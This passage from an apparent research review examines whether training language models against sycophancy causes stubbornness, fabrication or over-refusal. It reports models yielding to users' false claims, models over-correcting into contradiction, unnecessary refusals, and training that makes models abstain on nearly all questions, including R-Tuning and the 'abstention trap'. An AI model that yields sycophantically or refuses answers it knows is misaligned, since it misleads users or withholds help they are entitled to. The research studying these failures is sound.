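| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
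| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training reduced updating by more than it reduced yielding, as the argument predicts. True-or-false questions may be especially prone to this because they leave only two answers, so a general reluctance to switch blocks both corrections and lapses. On PopQA, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points, more than on EX-FEVER, and updating rose. Contrary to what a trade-off would predict, training on the evidence examples alone also reduced yielding on PopQA, by 26.4 points.

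Across all four models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one updating rate fell in nine of those 12. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the better replies, reduced yielding in 13 combinations, and at least one updating rate fell in nine of them. These counts make the trade-off look more regular than it is, because they include any fall, however small. Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA counts as a trade-off because one of its two updating rates fell by 3 points. The model gets about 67 of the 120 TruthfulQA test questions wrong, so 3 points is about two questions. Most of the large falls were on EX-FEVER and AQuA.

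The joint results matter most for the argument because joint training changes the examples but not the method. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its improvement in yielding and updating no longer fell, so nearly all the stubbornness in the most dramatic case came from examples missing from the training set. Adding those examples is a good but incomplete remedy. In the three models other than Qwen3, the number of trade-offs fell from nine in 12 to four in 12, and in the AQuA row above, joint training made yielding worse.

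Qwen3-8B was an exception, because anti-pressure preference training raised its yielding on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues therefore count these runs as failures, not trade-offs. Joint training produced a trade-off on three of the four datasets. They attribute the difficulty to the model already yielding little and updating often before training. The training method must also matter, because fine-tuning on the same preferred replies reduced Qwen3's yielding on three of the four datasets.

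### Shared parts inside the model

Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence may rely on the same internal components, which would explain why better examples don't always separate them. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most influential for updating, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also moved the activations in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

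The similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Both directions measure the change from the model's state with no follow-up to its state after one, so any effect of simply receiving a second message will appear in both. Lee (2026) withdrew a comparable measurement in *Room to Reconsider*. The cosine between the directions for yielding and for self-correction was 0.785, but the same calculation with randomly shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

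Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. When they then steered the models on TruthfulQA, the number of settings that improved both updating rates without increasing yielding rose from five to ten out of 36. The improvements are small, however. Llama-3.1-8B's best setting reduced yielding by 9.4 percentage points, or five questions out of about 53.

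Shapira and colleagues have better evidence that sycophancy and accepting corrections depend on some of the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each have billions of weights, they looked for those that supported sycophantic replies and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models kept most of their general abilities and deferred less to users, even under kinds of pressure not used to choose the weights. They also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source gave them the right one.

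The size of this loss differed between the models. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it asserted. In Llama, removing the weights reduced the effect of a user's false claim by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's true claim by 53%, so the procedure weakened useful updating more than it weakened sycophancy. In Qwen, the corresponding reductions were 42% and 25%.

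They then repeated the search using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. Between 30% and 39% of the weights it found were the same as before, compared with only about 1% for a search based on plain trivia questions. But two searches for sycophancy on different samples of examples shared 70% to 85%, so yielding and updating appear to use some shared weights and some separate ones. The procedure also protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, but not those that mattered for updating, which the anti-pressure training set had also left out. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss a better set of protected examples would have prevented.

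### Less sycophantic models and less receptive ones

The training experiments by Ma and colleagues used models with at most eight billion parameters. The evidence on frontier models comes from comparisons and prompts. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model adopted an answer suggested by the user, and how often it adopted the same answer from a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly, and half were right answers to questions it had missed. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would therefore rank far ahead of Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but far behind it on a test of receptiveness alone.

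Confidence could explain this difference without any trade-off, because a model that is surer of its answers will resist everyone. So the team also compared each model's behavior with and without system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. The prompts mentioned only the user, but models adopted fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources as well as from users. In the frontier models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87. Since half the suggestions were wrong, some of the drop in adoption improved accuracy. But Shapira and colleagues consider it reasonable to follow a credible source even when the source turns out to be mistaken.

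Bhalla and Gligorić's experiments with prompts suggest that wording matters a great deal. Their plain instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 over-corrected and became more likely to contradict the user than without the instruction. The counterfactual procedure instead takes a model through five questions, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite and what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption.

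Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arguments for or against the claim in 100 debate questions, under the same procedure, and found that evidence still changed the model's answers. When the user leaned toward yes, the model answered yes about 42% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. But they didn't test the evidence without the procedure, so the results can't show whether the procedure weakened its effect. They also ran this test on only one model, using questions with no agreed answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users on these questions, did so more under the procedure.

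Anti-sycophancy instructions can also make models express uncertainty instead of yielding or holding firm. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added such an instruction to prompts in which the user held a false belief. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek and Doubao switched from a correct answer to expressing uncertainty at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. The rates were lower with reasoning on. A test that recorded only whether the model kept or changed its answer would not show that these models had begun to abstain.

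### When the user's hint is right

Mohammad Beigi and colleagues introduce a training method called SMART in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. The method searches through many chains of reasoning, rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer, and trains the model on those rewards. To test for over-correction, they added "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure" to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. The table gives the percentage of these hints that the models accepted.

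| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| SMART | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

A high acceptance rate means little by itself, because a model that agreed with every user would score 100%. Step-by-step prompting gave Qwen2.5 a high acceptance rate, but the model's accuracy when the user's question contained false information fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data raised that accuracy to 21.6%, and SMART raised it to 50.3%. The fine-tuned model was therefore worse than the SMART model at both resisting false information and accepting true information, so ordinary anti-sycophancy fine-tuning had not reached the best achievable combination of the two.

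The test can't show how much any of the methods reduced receptiveness, because it doesn't include the models as they were before this training. The hint also contains no evidence. A user who guesses and admits to being unsure gives the model little reason to change its answer, even if the guess is right, so some of the cases where a model rejected the hint and stayed wrong are weak examples of stubbornness.

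Rejecting a correct hint may not matter if the model then finds the answer by itself. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 received both a correct hint and a wrong one for each of 500 mathematics problems. With four standard self-correction methods, it accepted every correct hint and followed 8–11% of the wrong ones. With a method that checked the reasoning process, it followed none of the wrong hints but accepted only 88% of the correct ones. When it rejected a correct hint, it worked through the problem again, which mostly added computation rather than reducing accuracy. With this method, 90.5% of its final answers were correct, against 84–86% with the others, so a little resistance to good advice was worthwhile here. On questions of pure recall, though, a model that rejects a correct hint can't work out the answer instead.

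### Reply length and self-correction

A bare objection gives a model no reason to change its answer, but it can prompt the model to check its work. Lee measured how often models yielded to such an objection and how often they corrected themselves. A model answered a four-option question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply before choosing its final option. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply in tokens (word fragments).

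When limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The shorter limit had mainly made self-correction look rarer than it was. With the same change in limit, Qwen3-8B's self-correction rate rose from 21.8% to 43.1%, while the share of right answers it abandoned barely changed.

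Whether objections help overall depends on these rates and on how often the model was right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the yielding rate and *c* the self-correction rate. If the user objects to every answer, the model loses a share *ak* of right answers and gains (1 − *a*)*c*. Accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when (1 − a)c is greater than ak. Adding ac to both sides gives c > a(c + k), and therefore

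a < c / (c + k)

On 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B with long replies first gets 660 right and 340 wrong. After the objections, it drops 90 of the right answers and corrects 147 of the wrong ones, which raises its accuracy by 5.7 points. At these rates, objections would lower its accuracy only if it started above the break-even point of 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, and it started at 66%. With short replies, it drops 55 right answers and corrects 42 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls by 1.3 points. Accuracy can also fall with long replies. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% on a set of science questions, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, though this was within the margin of error.

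The rule is arithmetic, so it applies to any model, but it is harder to satisfy for more accurate ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, indiscriminate objections improve its accuracy only if its self-correction rate is more than 19 times its yielding rate. Real users don't object indiscriminately, so for a deployed assistant, *a* should be the share of right answers among those that users dispute. That share will be lower than the assistant's overall accuracy if users have any ability to notice errors.

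Reply length also affects whether yielding and self-correction look like the same tendency. Lee trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the wrong answers it would keep from those it would correct, then used the classifier to predict which *right* answers the model would drop. With short replies, this worked in all three models tested and improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. With 1,024 tokens for the reply, the classifier added nothing to those predictions. The activations came from just before the reply, so the difference must arise while the model is writing.

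Lee found no way of steering that reduced yielding without also reducing self-correction. In Qwen3-4B, steering along one direction cut yielding from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5% and did not improve accuracy. These runs did not let the model reason before answering, and the steering experiments by Ma and colleagues also scored answers without a free reply. Yielding and self-correction may be easier to separate in a model that can reason first.

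These findings don't rule out that anti-sycophancy training makes models stubborn. Lee trained no models, and if models correct themselves more in long replies, training that discourages them from changing their answers could remove more self-correction. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, one wording of the objection, and compressed versions of models with up to eight billion parameters. It does show that a test with very short replies can make a model seem to have little self-correction to lose.

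### Old errors and new claims

A model that keeps a wrong answer despite evidence leaves the user with a false answer, but this does not mean that it has begun to fabricate more. In approximate figures from Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B at first misjudges about 374 of 1,000 true-or-false claims in EX-FEVER. Before anti-pressure training, it corrects 80% of these errors when shown evidence, leaving 75. After the training, it corrects about 26%, leaving 276. The trained model ends with about 200 more false answers, but it had given all of them before the user objected, so keeping them adds no new fabrications, even if some were fabricated at the start.

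This calculation assumes the model's first answers stay the same. But in the experiment, the model's accuracy on the neutral questions also fell by 7.1 points. Stubbornness can't explain that drop, because a neutral question contains no correction for the model to refuse.

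## Does training against sycophancy produce new false claims?

"Confident error" is a common complaint about models trained against sycophancy, but it can mean three things. Suppose a user asks such a model when Adam Kalai finished his dissertation (2001). The model may answer 2005 and stick to that after the user quotes the title page, which is a stubborn error but adds no new false claim. It may reject the user's suggestion of 2005 and answer 2002 instead, which is displacement. Or it may answer 2002 when the user has suggested nothing, although before the training it would have said "I don't know". This is spillover, and only spillover shows an increased tendency to fabricate.

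### Accuracy on neutral questions

Ma and colleagues also report accuracy on the neutral questions. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, after anti-pressure preference training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +7.8 | −7.1 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.8 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +4.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −8.5 |
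| Qwen3-8B | −0.8 | +2.2 | +0.9 | −5.3 |

Accuracy rose in eight cases and fell in eight, and the average change was −0.2 points. Most of the large falls were on AQuA, which has only 247 test questions, so each of those falls amounts to 13 to 21 questions.

The drops in accuracy also don't seem to result from lower sycophancy. In Gemma, the training cut yielding on PopQA by 41.6 points and accuracy by only 0.2, whereas on AQuA it cut yielding by 4.2 points and accuracy by 8.5. Qwen3 lost 5.3 points of accuracy on AQuA while its yielding rose by 9.9. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the joint set, which adds examples of updating on evidence, its yielding on EX-FEVER still fell by 26.4 points, but its accuracy rose by 2.6.

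Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies hurt accuracy more than preference training did. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 16 cases, by an average of 2.3 points over all 16. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.0 points on EX-FEVER, twice as much as under preference training, although its yielding fell by only 10.5 points, compared with 32.9 under preference training. If reducing sycophancy necessarily lowered accuracy, the method that reduced sycophancy less should also have lowered accuracy less.

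None of this measures fabrication directly, however. Three of the four datasets offer fixed options, and a model that picks the wrong option in an algebra problem has not invented a fact. PopQA is closer because its questions are open, but even there, accuracy can't show whether false claims increased, because wrong answers and abstentions both count as incorrect. Suppose a model answers 350 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 450 wrong and abstains on 200. After training, it answers 428 correctly, gets 572 wrong and never abstains. Its accuracy has risen by 7.8 points, as Llama-3.1-8B's did on PopQA, but it now makes 122 more false claims. If it had still abstained on 200 questions, with the same rise in accuracy, it would have made 78 fewer false claims than before training.

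Training against sycophancy may have produced new false claims in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to make the small model Phi-3 less sycophantic. With one of the two test prompts, sycophancy fell from 26% to 14%, and accuracy on 100 true-or-false questions asked without a user's hint rose from 85% to 92%. But before training, 13 of the replies to those questions were unreadable and counted as wrong, and only two of the readable replies were false. After training, all 100 were readable and eight were false. With the other prompt, accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, while readable false answers rose from four to seven.

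These numbers are too small to establish an increase, and an unreadable reply may not be an abstention. Still, the first prompt produced 13 more readable replies, with a net increase of seven right answers and six wrong ones, about what guessing would produce.

### Where the user's false answers go

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, by Geng Liu and colleagues, reports false and uncertain answers separately for prompts that tell a model not to be sycophantic. The researchers put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search queries to Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". They asked each question neutrally, with a wrong user belief and with a right one, then repeated the two versions containing a belief with an anti-sycophancy instruction. The table gives percentages of all replies without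 and with the instruction.

| Model, reasoning | False, user wrong | Uncertain, user wrong | False, user right | Uncertain, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, off | 26.8 → 26.0 | 21.5 → 19.6 | 21.2 → 23.8 | 21.8 → 20.3 |
| Qwen, on | 41.4 → 33.5 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 25.7 → 31.3 | 3.4 → 4.4 |
| DeepSeek, off | 22.1 → 15.8 | 30.5 → 36.9 | 22.6 → 16.3 | 29.3 → 38.8 |
| DeepSeek, on | 26.9 → 22.8 | 18.3 → 25.6 | 18.5 → 17.4 | 17.6 → 25.4 |
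| Doubao, off | 21.6 → 12.3 | 36.3 → 50.0 | 15.5 → 10.2 | 31.8 → 47.3 |
| Doubao, on | 31.1 → 31.5 | 5.9 → 10.0 | 21.8 → 20.1 | 5.1 → 10.4 |

A yes-or-no question has only one false answer. If the user is wrong, they have already given that answer, so a false answer from the model repeats theirs. The model can therefore introduce a new false claim only when the user is right, by contradicting them.

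DeepSeek and Doubao gave fewer false answers in those cases and answered "Uncertain" more often. When the user was wrong, Doubao without reasoning gave 13.7 points more uncertain replies, of which 9.3 points replaced false answers and the rest replaced correct ones. When the user was right, most of the increase replaced correct answers, so the instruction also caused many unnecessary refusals to answer.

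DeepSeek without reasoning is unusual because, before the instruction, it answered falsely about as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right, so users' beliefs had little net effect on its errors. The instruction cut false answers by 6.3 points in both conditions. It seems to have made the model more cautious in general, which is a change of threshold.

Qwen, by contrast, gave 7.9 points fewer false answers with the instruction when the user was wrong, but 5.6 points more when the user was right (both with reasoning on). At these rates, the instruction would increase the total number of false answers if users were right more than about 59% of the time. Most of the added errors were probably not new. Without the instruction, Qwen gave false answers 29.3% of the time on neutral prompts and 25.7% of the time when the user was right. The instruction removed this improvement, which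 accounts for 3.6 of the 5.6 points. The other 2.0 points put Qwen above its neutral rate, which suggests some additional false claims. With reasoning off, Qwen also ended above its neutral rate when the user was right, at 23.8% against 20.6%. DeepSeek and Doubao both ended below their neutral rates when the user was right.

The study also found a case where sycophancy led to unsupported claims and reducing it removed some of them. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the user's false belief on 56.1% of the questions it had answered "Uncertain" when asked neutrally. The instruction reduced that share by 18.2 percentage points.

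The instruction told the models not to accommodate the user's view, but it also defined when to reply "Uncertain", which the other prompts did not do. The extra abstentions may come entirely from that definition. One of Shapira and colleagues' anti-sycophancy prompts has the same problem, since it tells the model to state uncertainty directly. Liu and colleagues also never gave the instruction with a neutral question, so their results can show displacement but not spillover. Finally, prompting does not change a model's weights, so training could have different effects.

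### Training a model to ignore the hint

Training can also directly teach a model to give the answer it would give to a neutral prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Alex Irpan, Alexander Turner and colleagues test two ways of doing this.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to give its neutral reply even when the user prefers a wrong answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state before it replies. It compares a clean prompt, which is the question alone, with a wrapped one that adds the user's preference, and minimises the average, over layers l and positions t, of

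‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share.

The researchers trained on other question sets and tested on MMLU. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which the model picked the user's wrong option. They measured accuracy on the same questions without the user's suggestion. The table shows percentages before and after BCT.

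| Model | Picks the user's wrong option | Neutral MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 → 38.3 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 → 20.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 → 26.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 → 20.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 → 10.8 | 90.3 → 89.1 |

In the four Gemma models, sycophancy fell by 10 to 13 points and accuracy did not fall. ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in these models, but accuracy dropped by 2.4 points in the smallest one. It also dropped by 2.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where sycophancy barely changed. For each method, Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best combined score for sycophancy and accuracy. The table therefore shows what well-tuned training can achieve. This is the right kind of evidence against an unavoidable tradeoff between reducing sycophancy and preserving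 accuracy, but a run with less tuning might do worse.

In their comparison with old training data, fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies written by the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and raised the rate at which it picked the user's wrong option from 14.0% to 18.6%. The poor quality of the replies caused these results, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might have blamed the anti-sycophancy training.

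An older result is ambiguous in the same way. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) fine-tuned a model to reason in the style of OpenAI's o1. The model's score on questions containing misleading answers rose from 89.7% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on three sets of plain factual questions fell by 0.2, 1.3 and 6.4 points. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but the training did not target sycophancy, and imitating another model's reasoning may have made the model worse at recalling facts for unrelated reasons.

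Consistency training does replace some of the user's false claims with the model's own, almost by design, because it trains the model to give its neutral answer, which may be wrong. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests how often this would happen. Researchers copied the model's activations on a neutral prompt into its processing of the same prompt with a user's wrong answer added, and the model then avoided that answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. The model gets about 39% of neutral questions wrong, and each has three wrong options, so it would pick the user's option by chance about 13% of the time. That accounts for nearly all of the 14% of cases in which it still did. A perfectly consistent model would answer 61% of the questions correctly and give a wrong answer other than the user's on about 26%. Some of those wrong answers would replace the user's, but the model would have given all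 of them on neutral prompts anyway.

On open questions, BCT should roughly preserve the model's existing rate of fabrication. When a user suggests an answer, BCT trains the model to respond as it would have without the suggestion, whether that response is "I don't know" or an invented date.

Methods that train toward the correct answer carry a different risk, because a model rewarded for firmly contradicting a user on a point it knows nothing about is being taught to guess. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. The method worked best when they first removed claims that the model didn't know to be true or false. They did this to reduce sycophancy, but it may also affect fabrication. Whether leaving such examples in increases fabrication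 remains untested.

### A model that would not simply say yes

A strange example of over-correction comes from steering. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied why groups of chatbots left to talk among themselves drift toward the same few ideas. They suspected sycophancy, so they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from it. They found a sycophancy direction by comparing the model's activations on answers that matched a user's stance with those on answers that did not, then subtracted that direction at one layer.

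When asked whether it agreed that 2+2=4, the unsteered model said yes. At the steering strength chosen for the experiments, it began with "No", said in garbled words that it had no ability to disagree, and then called the statement a mathematical fact "not open to disagreement".

The model still gave the sum as a fact, so this is not a fabrication, but it could no longer affirm the sum plainly. Buchan's experiment on the same model suggests why, since steering against agreement also reduced agreement with true statements. Kong and colleagues built their direction from survey questions about opinions, where agreeing with the user is never simply correct, so their examples did not separate deferring to the user from ordinary agreement.

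This result doesn't show a trade-off either. At this steering strength, the model was still sycophantic on the researchers' own measure, though its typical odds of preferring the answer that matched the user's stance had fallen from about 4.6 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. Doubling the strength lowered the odds to about 1.3 to 1 but made the text brittle and contrarian. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in larger models with little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that this kind of steering is a poor tool.

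Kong and colleagues also steered the model strongly in the *agreeable* direction, and it output "yes" followed by the word "arithmetic" over and over. Strong steering in either direction can evidently damage the model's output, so garbled text can't be counted as an effect of reducing sycophancy. The milder reply about 2+2 looks like a mixture of over-correction and damage. Steering in a random direction with the same strength would help separate them, because it should cause the damage without the contrarianism.

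### The missing measurement

A literature search found no study that counts a model's invented facts or citations before and after training against sycophancy, though two came close. A longer search might find one.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used separate directions for sycophancy and hallucination in three models. They fine-tuned each model on examples of one failure while adding the matching direction to its activations, which was meant to reduce how much the weights changed to produce that failure. They then tested the models without the added direction. At the highest steering strength, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a sycophancy score of 27.9%, down from at least 89% without steering. But they report each failure only for the models steered against that failure. Measuring hallucination in the models steered against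 sycophancy, using the score they already had, would have given a first answer on whether reducing sycophancy increases hallucination.

Their results also show that a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that fabrication hasn't changed. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B against hallucination, its MMLU score stayed close to 70%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The fine-tuning examples had weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Either way, MMLU did not reflect a very large change in behaviour, so it could also miss a change in fabrication.

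Pandey trained two models against sycophancy, using 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A classifier trained to detect sycophancy from the models' activations recognised false statements about as well after this training as before. This suggests that the internal signal of falsehood remained intact, which makes it less likely that the models had lost the ability to distinguish true statements from false ones. But a model can keep that signal and still answer a question when it should abstain. The simplest check would be to ask the trained models similar trivia questions with no opinion attached and count the wrong answers and abstentions separately, but Pandey's main results don't include this.

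## Do penalties on false claims make models refuse too much?

A developer can also start with fabrication and penalize false claims. The model may then avoid the penalty by saying less, even when it knows the answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that penalties on false claims are needed because most tests, like outcome-based training, give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. They conclude that adding hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They propose that ordinary tests subtract points for wrong answers and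 state the penalty in the question.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

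Suppose a calibrated model is asked 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its chance of being right on each question is 95% in the first group, 80% in the second, 60% in the third, 40% in the fourth and 10% in the fifth. The table shows the expected results.

| Penalty L | Answers if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
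| 1 | 0.5 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 22 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 38 |

As the penalty rises, the model drops its least reliable answers first, so it loses more right answers for each additional wrong one it avoids. A penalty of 1 removes 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Raising it to 3 removes another 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and raising it to 9 removes another 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones.

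Of the 40 questions the model declines to answer with a penalty of 1, it would have answered 10 correctly, but it can't distinguish those 10 from the other 30. The penalty changes only the model's confidence threshold for answering, so losing fewer right answers at the same penalty would require more knowledge or a better ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The best penalty also depends on the use. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz can tolerate more wrong answers than someone checking a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the penalty is unstated, no single model will be best for everyone, unless it is always right. If each question states the confidence threshold for answering, one model could adjust to it and be best at every threshold.

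Current models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, scores models by right answers minus wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right. Together these figures imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Fable would rank above Carbon if there were no penalty for wrong answers, and below it if the penalty were more than about half a point. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show what a penalty does to either one.

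### A three-level reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a penalty of 1: a right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each question and judges each reply against the others. A reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

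A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. They trained on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, false answers and abstentions, in that order. "Retrieval" means the model received documents relevant to the question.

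| Model | Retrieval | Prompting only | Binary reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

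Wei and colleagues emphasise Llama's result on CRAG with retrieval. Compared with prompting, the three-level reward cut false answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, raised accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6% and raised abstentions from 7.7% to 24.0%. The binary reward raised accuracy further on the same questions, to 60.3%, so the caution trained by the three-level reward came with a smaller gain in accuracy. Averaged over the four sets, the three-level reward gave Llama 7.8 points fewer right answers than the binary reward and 28.9 points fewer false ones.

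If the binary-trained Llama had randomly withheld 36.8% of its answers, its right answers would have fallen by about 19 points and its false ones by 18. The model trained with three levels did much better than that, so it mostly withheld the answers it should have.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the threshold for answering is (1 + a)/2 when the abstention reward is a, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced false answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced false answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The second increase therefore lost more right answers for each false one it removed, as in the example of 100 questions.

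Cruder training can cause far more refusal. One of their baselines, R-Tuning, changes the answer to "I don't know" for every training question that the model failed in all of 256 attempts, then trains the model to imitate the resulting labels. On grade-school mathematics, which was not part of the training, Llama trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. Before training, it had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so the refusals came from R-Tuning's method, and a model can be taught to abstain without so many of them.

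### How a model learns to refuse everything

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got poor results with the same three-level reward in *KARL*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model's accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 38.7% with prompting alone and 56.3% with a binary reward, and it abstained on 53.6% of the questions. When they used small training batches, the model soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped, because all replies in a group earned the same reward and every advantage was zero.

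Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, seven wrong and one "I don't know", and that a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention 0. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38. Lowering the reward for abstention, even to −0.95, would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. Early in training, groups of this kind outnumbered the other groups that affected abstention, so training pushed the model strongly and often toward abstaining.

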